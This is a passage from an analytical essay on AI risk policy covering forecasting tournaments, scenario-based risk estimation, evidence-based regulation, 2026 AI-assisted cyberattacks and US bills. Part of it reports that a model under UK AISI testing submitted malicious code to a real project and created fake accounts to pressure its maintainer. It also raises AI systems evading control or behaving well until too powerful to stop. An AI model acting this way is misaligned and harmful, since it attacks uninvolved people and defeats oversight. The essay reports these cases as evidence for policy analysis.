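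That is true, but we can infer less from her choice than he suggests. In the invented table, a minister who picks licensing might think the chance of danger is 5% or 40%, and one who follows maximin would pick the ban whatever the chance. We can infer a probability from her ban only if we assume she was maximising expected value, and whether she should is the point in dispute.

The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule object that probabilities obtained this way have no credible basis. They conclude that it is equally rational to choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome or the one with the best best-case outcome. Phillips-Robins replies that the biases that distort probability estimates also distort rules of thumb, so officials should try to make better estimates. This is reasonable advice if officials can tell which estimates are better.

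### Stories for underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. The procedure builds on an exercise in the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which sends insurers a detailed account of a fictional attack. One account describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and gives the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. Insurers must estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical care.

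For AI, one team would write similarly detailed stories about catastrophes. In the paper's example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the result and commission another story.

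The calculation is a standard one from insurance. The total loss over a period t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that period, which is random, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen λ times a year on average and cost ξ each on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. For example, one catastrophe every 50 years at $200 billion each comes to $4 billion a year.

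The model divides catastrophes into three groups: observed, imagined but not yet seen, and unimagined. Each new story moves a catastrophe out of the last group and lets underwriters price it. An analyst who relies only on history will miss many of the imagined ones. If π is her chance of noticing such a risk anyway, she underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. With a π of 20%, she would miss $3.2 billion of the $4 billion expected loss.

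However, this formula compares her estimate with the underwriters', not with the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assume the errors average out to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody has grounds for assuming this about AI, least of all for the likelihoods. The Atlanta exercise does not help much, because its questions to insurers are mainly about losses. Insurers know what buildings and medical care cost but have no comparable records of how often terrorists would attack in this way.

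Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is the most useful part of the proposal. People who spend weeks imagining a disaster may come to believe in it, whereas an independent underwriter can say that it will almost certainly never happen. This safeguard fails if the underwriters are just as frightened. Carpenter and colleagues show that an inflated estimate could then push the total high enough that a regulator would delay or ban AI, especially in early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

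They also acknowledge that their model treats catastrophes as independent, though one attack may inspire others and a failed power grid could disrupt financial markets. They add that a misaligned AI might choose harms that nobody had written about, so some of the stories should perhaps stay secret. They think the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it.

### How the forecasters have scored

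Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence on whether anyone can estimate these likelihoods well. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 "superforecasters" (people with very accurate records on short-range questions) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

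Few of the AI experts or superforecasters changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. In Tokson's survey, most experts reportedly said 10% or more, so the answer depends heavily on whom the organisers ask and how. Whether these differences matter for policy depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. In the invented table, having no rule is best at both medians, though only just at 3%, but licensing would be best at both if the catastrophe were a hundred times worse.

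By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
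| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further from the truth. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that superforecasters' estimates deserve trust if anyone's do. The evidence is limited, though, because the four results are closely related, with better general-purpose models contributing to all of them, and because people can underestimate AI's progress while overestimating the harm it will do. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which both groups also underestimated AI's test scores. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

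Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. They easily beat educated members of the public, but as individuals they did no better than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use forecasters' short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views deserve the most weight, but it found that the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

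AI systems have since caught up with people on short-range questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The AI team trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the professionals individually beat every AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test in July 2026, with the caveat that the superforecasters had last made forecasts for it in 2024.

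AI forecasting systems could make forecasting much cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). A government could now ask these systems thousands of questions, including enough about rare events to check whether those given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time.

### Why short-range skill may not transfer

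Typical questions in the spring 2026 contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Forecasters can look up past figures for many such questions, and they learn the answers within months, so they can correct their mistakes. They can't practice this way on forecasts of extinction. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that exceptional skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another.

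Some forecasting habits that work well on short-range questions could be harmful here. Metaculus tells its AI forecasters to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions about the next few months, and the slow pace of change helps explain why a formula that assumed no change did so well in the 2022 tournament. But favoring the status quo may also have contributed to the superforecasters' errors about AI. No one knows how much weight to give it when the feared event would be unprecedented.

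Ministers also want to know how much licensing would reduce the danger, which requires forecasts of the chance of catastrophe with and without it. Alexander puts such conditional forecasts first on his list of open problems for AI forecasters. They are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened if a country had made the other choice.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that estimates of the chance of extinction by AI lack a baseline in which nobody tries to prevent it. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but companies make AI systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A forecast of 3% therefore means little unless the forecaster explains what she expects companies and governments to do.

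### What would settle the matter

No one can check a forecast of extinction, but there are ways to test whether such estimates deserve any weight. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of milestones if the outcomes are meaningful. They note that Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Questions about AI's effects on jobs or serious incidents would be more useful to governments.

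The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If the people who do best on these medium-range questions share a view about extinction, that view will deserve more weight. Narayanan and Kapoor's case will be stronger if there is still no link between forecasters' accuracy and their views about extinction.

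A government could test Dark Speculation by giving the same scenarios to several groups of underwriters who do not confer. Officials should ignore the groups' likelihood estimates if they differ a hundredfold, as some of the 2022 forecasts did, but a difference of only threefold would mean that the method at least gives consistent answers. The organisers could also include disguised versions of rare disasters with known frequencies, such as dam failures, to check the underwriters' accuracy.

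Better records of small AI failures might eventually let forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe as they do for asteroids. If investigators counted the cases in which AI systems evaded human control, and found that more serious cases were rarer in a regular pattern, forecasters could extrapolate to the worst ones. This would work only if large failures have the same causes as small ones. That is a safe assumption about asteroids, but it would be wrong about an AI system that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop.

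## Does waiting for evidence cost more than acting early?

Forecasters can extrapolate from small AI failures only if somebody records them, and developers gain little by publicising their own. People who want to wait for evidence therefore have to explain where it will come from, while those who want to act early have to explain who would bear the losses if the danger turned out not to exist.

A simple calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose that a danger is real with probability p. If it is real, a rule would prevent net harm of h a month, and waiting delays the rule by W months. If it isn't, an early rule costs c a month until somebody repeals it R months later. Acting early is cheaper on average when

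p × h × W > (1 − p) × c × R

With invented values of 20% for p, 10 for h and 2 for c, waiting costs 48 if it takes 24 months, and acting early costs 96 if repeal takes 60 months, so the government should wait. If the early rule expires after 24 months unless legislators renew it, acting early costs only about 38, so the government should act early.

The formula does not suit an irreversible disaster, whose cost cannot sensibly be measured by the month. It also treats the length of the wait, W, as fixed, although it depends partly on whether anyone is looking for evidence.

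### How a demand for proof can keep proof from appearing

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) start from that dependence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They are responding to people who want governments to hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. The investor Martin Casado, for example, would keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it poses beyond that of older computer systems. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the evidence now available is a biased sample, so a government that relies on it alone will keep missing the same kinds of danger.

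Companies choose what to disclose about their AI systems. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers learned little. Some harms are also hard to measure. A developer can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still make subtler associations that few tests detect. A good safety record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Many AI researchers also take money from the companies that regulation would affect.

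Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and oil companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They print three statements with the subject blacked out and ask readers to guess the source of each. The statements come from a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047. The exercise is a fair warning about motives but poor evidence about AI, because someone opposing a pointless rule would use the same words.

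Their proposal depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would reduce that ignorance. They list 15 such rules.

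| Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|
| Let the government see what exists | A national AI institute; registration of frontier models, even those a company uses only internally |
| Make developers keep records | Basic facts and intended uses; the developer's own risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security; computing power; shutdown procedures |
| Let others check the records | Independent risk assessments; full documents for regulators and redacted ones for the public; courts that can compare a defendant's records with those of its peers |
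| Bring problems to light | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

One reason to require records is that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent can use the document in court. An engineer who emails her manager about a flaw may therefore create a liability for her employer. If every developer has to keep records, staying silent is no longer the safe choice, and a company whose records look careless beside a rival's has a reason to improve.

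By their count, in February 2025 the EU had adopted nine of the 15 rules in full and five in part. The UK had only its AI institute.

Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the drawbacks. They are right that registering a model means little more than paperwork. But if a company cannot release a model until an independent assessor has finished, a rule about the company's procedures also limits what it may do. Records of today's models also would not reveal a danger that appears only in a more capable one.

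Still, the argument removes much of the disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most early restrictions, also want incident reports, transparency and protection for whistleblowers. The remaining dispute is over whether to restrict what developers may build and release, and Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to delay such restrictions.

### What California's experts took from history

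After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how the state should govern frontier AI. They responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Casper and colleagues criticise an earlier article, with Rishi Bommasani as lead author, which said that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. The California report takes no position on any bill, but its conclusions are close to the position of Casper and colleagues. It recommends rules that generate evidence, and it treats modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

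The first of its three main histories is that of the internet. Engineers designed the early network for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already warning about security, and a 1976 article had counted 339 computer crimes with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself uncontrollably and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but did not fix the underlying weaknesses, which were very hard to remove by the time the internet became commercial.

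For consumer products, Bommasani and colleagues look mainly at tobacco. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research agreed, but the companies paid for publicity that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking may be hazardous. Weak federal regulation also overrode stronger state efforts. Under a 1998 settlement, the companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

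The energy industry behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute connected rising carbon dioxide with melting ice caps and rising seas, and ExxonMobil's scientists later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%. In public, the industry called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this that companies' expertise should be used, but outsiders should verify what they say. They are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives.

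The histories of tobacco and energy provide a strong case for disclosure and audits, since companies in both industries hid or disputed existing evidence. They are much less helpful for deciding what to do when nobody has the evidence yet, as with loss of control. The internet is a better comparison because people had to make design choices before most of the harm occurred. But it is unclear how much an early security law would have saved, or what it would have cost. The openness that let Morris's program spread also helped the internet grow. The report's figures do not settle the question, because it puts annual damage in the United States at millions of dollars and, in the next sentence, puts losses to consumers at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

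The report also describes rules that worked. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. The government estimates that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades, and cars remained just as useful. However, road deaths were common and easy to count long before the rule, so seat belts show the harm of delay after the evidence is in, whereas acting before then involves a different risk.

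### Warnings and attacks in 2026

Events in 2026 are a more direct test, because officials predicted a harm from AI, it occurred, and the public could see what governments did about it.

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyberattack and cyberdefence within months. Some early evidence came from tests that went wrong. In July the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, models from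 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

The test is useful evidence that a model can attack strangers without anyone telling it to, but because the safeguards were off, it cannot show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The evidence came from the kind of institute at the top of Casper and colleagues' list.

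Criminals and spies were using AI too. In August the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies said attackers had used AI-written scripts against Siemens controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other industrial equipment. The agencies called this an active threat and "not a theoretical risk", as Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*.

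The size of the problem took longer to become clear. On 22 September Martin wrote that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

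These statements may not conflict, because attacks can rise markedly and still be far fewer than newly found flaws. Even so, the public learned of the rise about two months after it began. Cyberattacks are among the most closely watched AI harms, and people usually notice eventually when their systems stop working. A harm that nobody monitors, or that an AI system is hiding, could go unreported for much longer.

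On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been hitting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026) also reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The FBI did not name the attackers or the targeted agencies. Without a count of the attacks or an estimate of the losses, outsiders cannot tell how large h has become.

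### What changed in Washington

The first response came from inside the industry, before the autumn attacks. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

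Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect any of these proposals to advance.

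On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the same day that he would never stifle AI's growth. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

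Deadlines were not set until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Casper and colleagues also list independent audits, but they want regulators to read the full reports and the public to see redacted ones. The reports will do little to inform policy if only a company's own board sees them.

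Much stronger proposals appeared in Congress the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
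| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators based inside the companies |
| Safety requirements | No binding federal standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government standards |
| Other powers | – | – | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

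None of the three was law in early December. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If METR's latest rate held, the tasks AI can complete would become 32 times longer over those 18 months.

Evidence seems to have changed what people proposed, but not yet what the law requires. The FRONTIER Act is the clearest example. The original version, which House members introduced on 23 July, had support from both parties and promised uniform national standards in place of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The December version would leave stronger state laws in place, and its original Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on.

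It is hard to say how much of this was due to the attacks. The first version came before the attacks, and Democrats have a reason to write more ambitious bills whatever the evidence, because they will take control of Congress in January. Companies reacted faster than legislators. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, though a company can reverse such a decision as quickly as it made it.

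### Attacks that ordinary security would have stopped

People who prefer to wait can find support in the same events. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and their tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't do before. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Many attackers used cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, together with hacking software originally written to test defences.

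If that is right, Congress's slowness did less damage than it seems. Requiring approval for new American models would not withdraw open models that people have already downloaded. Hospitals and town councils needed staff to install updates, and Kapoor and Narayanan have asked governments to pay for them.

This argument has limits. "Preventable" describes what organisations could have done, but many had put up with these flaws for years. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, also thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so the gap may widen. On 1 December the centre published a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Advice based on the autumn's attacks may not be enough for the following year's.

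The best case for calm is an episode from October. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and PHP's maintainers rushed out emergency patches on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before websites could install the fixes. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

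Five days is a short time, and a quiet break-in may not show up in the news. The episode is also an odd example of waiting, because the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others acted early. They temporarily limited access to their sites for fear of an attack that had not happened, and they could undo the measure within days. In terms of the formula, R was so small that a false alarm would have done them very little harm.

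### How often are alarms false?

If most early warnings turned out to be wrong, governments would have good reason to ignore the next one. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked into this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report. The agency's first volume of case studies, in 2001, covered dangers that governments recognised too late, so it left open how often they acted on false alarms.

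Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms and checked each against the scientific evidence. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if a government had taken precautions against a danger that later proved nonexistent or very small. Only four cases met that definition. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists still disagreed about it, the government had never regulated it, or the dispute was about exchanging one risk for another.

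The four were a feared swine flu epidemic in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a fungus that many people expected to ruin the American maize crop in 1971. The costs were mostly economic, except in the swine flu case. After a soldier died at an army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a small number of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill.

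Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases were ones that critics had complained about, not a sample of all precautionary rules. Finding only four false alarms among them therefore mainly shows that the critics chose poor examples. It does not give the error rate of precaution, though people sometimes quote it that way. The count also favours precaution because a case was not treated as a false alarm while scientists still disagreed, and some of those dangers may not exist. Once a government has banned a product, few people have a reason to keep testing whether it was safe, so these cases can stay unresolved forever.

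Failing to act on a real danger is a more visible mistake than acting on a false alarm. When a government ignores a danger, people eventually get sick and sue, but a medicine that nobody develops because of a false alarm leaves no trace. This difference would make false alarms look rarer than they are, though it doesn't show by how much.

### Asilomar and Germany's reactors

The cost of a false alarm depends greatly on how easily people can correct it, as two well-documented cases show.

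In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in 1976.

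Researchers then tested one of the feared cases by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years. In 1982 the United States approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that countless experiments had taken place without a reported incident.

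The original rules were probably much stricter than necessary. They delayed some research, but not by much, because scientists kept producing evidence that the NIH could use to revise its guidelines. The NIH could do this without a new law, since Congress passed none of the recombinant DNA bills it considered in 1977.

AI lacks several of these advantages. Most of the researchers at Asilomar depended on government grants, which gave the NIH power over them, whereas frontier AI developers are private companies in a commercial race. Biologists could also contain a dangerous organism and test it on mice, but AI researchers have no agreed way to test, safely and on a small scale, what happens when people lose control of a system more capable than its testers. Anthropic's waiting period is perhaps the closest to a pause of this kind, but the company can end it on its own.

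Germany's nuclear phase-out is the more expensive case. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 nuclear reactors within months and decided to close the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how the country's power plants would have run without the phase-out. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to consider the closures worthwhile.

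A supporter of the policy could answer that an average is a poor guide to a rare catastrophe, which returns to the dispute about fat tails. But the pollution was foreseeable, and Germany still closed its last three reactors in 2023. By then it had dismissed or retrained workers and stopped planning for nuclear power, so the decision had become harder to reverse each year. A ban on frontier AI could become hard to reverse in the same way.

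### Measuring the cost of waiting

None of these histories shows how likely a warning about AI is to be correct. Bommasani and colleagues chose tobacco and climate change knowing that the dangers were real, and Hansen and Tickner started from a list of supposed mistakes. To find the error rate, researchers would have to collect warnings when people first make them and follow every one to its outcome, including those that are later forgotten.

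A government could start such a list for AI now. Each entry would give the warning, its date, the expected harm and the result that would count against it. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 would probably be recorded as correct, at least about attacks. The warning that AI could help novices make biological weapons would remain unresolved. After a few years the list would show whether AI warnings of a given kind deserve more or less trust, though it would be of little use for judging warnings about extinction.

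Comparing harm across countries may be less informative than it seems, because people everywhere use much the same models. The EU and California now have binding rules for frontier developers, while the US government relies on a voluntary accord. But the EU's rules may also protect Americans, and the lack of a binding US federal rule may also harm Europeans. Researchers would learn more from differences in patching speed or incident reporting, which stay within borders.

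They could also break the wait into its parts. In 2026 it took about two months for the public to learn that attacks were rising. The SAFE AI Act would need 18 months after passage to take full effect, and the EU took more than three years to turn its first proposal for an AI law into a statute. In these cases, most of the wait was spent making law. Legislators can shorten that part without learning more about the danger, by agreeing in advance on the text of a law and on the evidence that would bring it to a vote.

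## Do worst-case scenarios improve decisions or distort them?

Legislators who agree on an emergency law in advance have to imagine the emergency, as do people who set triggers or rehearse crises. Psychologists have studied whether such scenarios improve or distort judgement, and Britain's pandemic planning is a real example of their use.

### Ignoring the odds

When an outcome provokes strong feelings, people often react to how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Sunstein named this habit "probability neglect" in a 2002 article. He draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

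| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the risk rose from 1% to 99%, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money but only 43% more to avoid an electric shock. A minister who has just read a frightening account of an AI-assisted epidemic might likewise support the same precautions whether the chance of one was 1% or 99%.

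Under maximin, that would not be a mistake, because the rule is designed to leave out probabilities. People in the experiment knew the odds, but nobody can tell a minister the odds of an AI catastrophe, so the experiment doesn't show that worried officials are wrong. It does suggest that frightened officials might not change their minds if better estimates became available.

### How branching stories inflate probabilities

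The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political and economic experts for almost 20 years, and used scenarios to test some of the experts. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes an exercise on whether Quebec would leave Canada. When Tetlock asked only that question, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. He then split the outcomes into detailed combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility, and asked for the probability of each. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

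The exercise harmed the better forecasters most. Tetlock calls experts "foxes" if they draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, and "hedgehogs" if they apply one big idea to everything. Foxes are usually more accurate, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1. Even after they scaled these figures down to add up to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. The exercise also did not make the hedgehogs more open-minded.

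The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a minister puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%. Her staff then describe an epidemic, a failed power grid, a coup and a loss of control, and she gives each a 2% chance. Her total is now about 8%, although she may have learned only that her staff can tell a story about each one. In the invented table used for the decision rules, this increase would make licensing the policy with the best expected value, instead of no rule.

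The increase could also be justified if she had overlooked one of the routes. Tetlock's totals had to be wrong because they were above 100%, but a total of 8% could be too high without being impossible. The underwriters in *Dark Speculation* would face the same problem because they would judge one story after another.

### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

Scenarios might still be useful if they made people less sure of a single forecast. Two early experiments with students had opposite results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker found that MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that psychology students who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group about forecasts of figures such as Chicago's murder rate.

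One possible reason is who wrote the scenarios. Researchers who found that confidence rose had generally given people finished scenarios, while those who found that it fell had asked people to write their own. Schoemaker thinks scenarios work by using one bias to counter another. People find detailed stories more believable than they should, so they take unlikely futures seriously and widen ranges that were too narrow. If he is right, the bias that distorted the foxes' probabilities may also make scenarios useful.

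Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied the question outside the classroom in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran three workshops in which American transport experts judged real projects, such as ports and railways, over a 30-year horizon. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario and the afternoon comparing several.

In the second workshop, experts changed 70% of their individual judgements, but their average confidence was 81% both before and after. The morning's scenario influenced the direction of these changes. When experts changed their minds about a project that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all projects. When a project was wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% for all projects. Experts who had been certain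 beforehand were much less likely to change their minds.

In the third workshop, the share of recommendations for committing money to specific projects, the least flexible way of investing, fell from 65% to 50% after experts had seen several scenarios. This supports using more than one scenario. But the workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect. No one knows yet whether the flexible choices were better.

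The best controlled evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of training in scenarios, 45 minutes of training in probability, or no training. The scenario course taught forecasters to imagine more futures and to avoid the error Tetlock described, letting probabilities add up to more than 1. The probability course taught forecasters to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

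Scenario training improved forecasting accuracy, and probability training improved it more. Both trained groups were also less overconfident than the untrained group. The differences were modest. In a question's first week, people working alone scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

The two courses could rank differently for AI catastrophes. The tournament's questions closed after about three months on average, and many concerned familiar kinds of events, such as whether a prime minister would leave office. The probability course relies heavily on finding similar past cases, which forecasters lack for an unprecedented disaster.

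### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Even accurate scenarios could distort policy by drawing attention away from other problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

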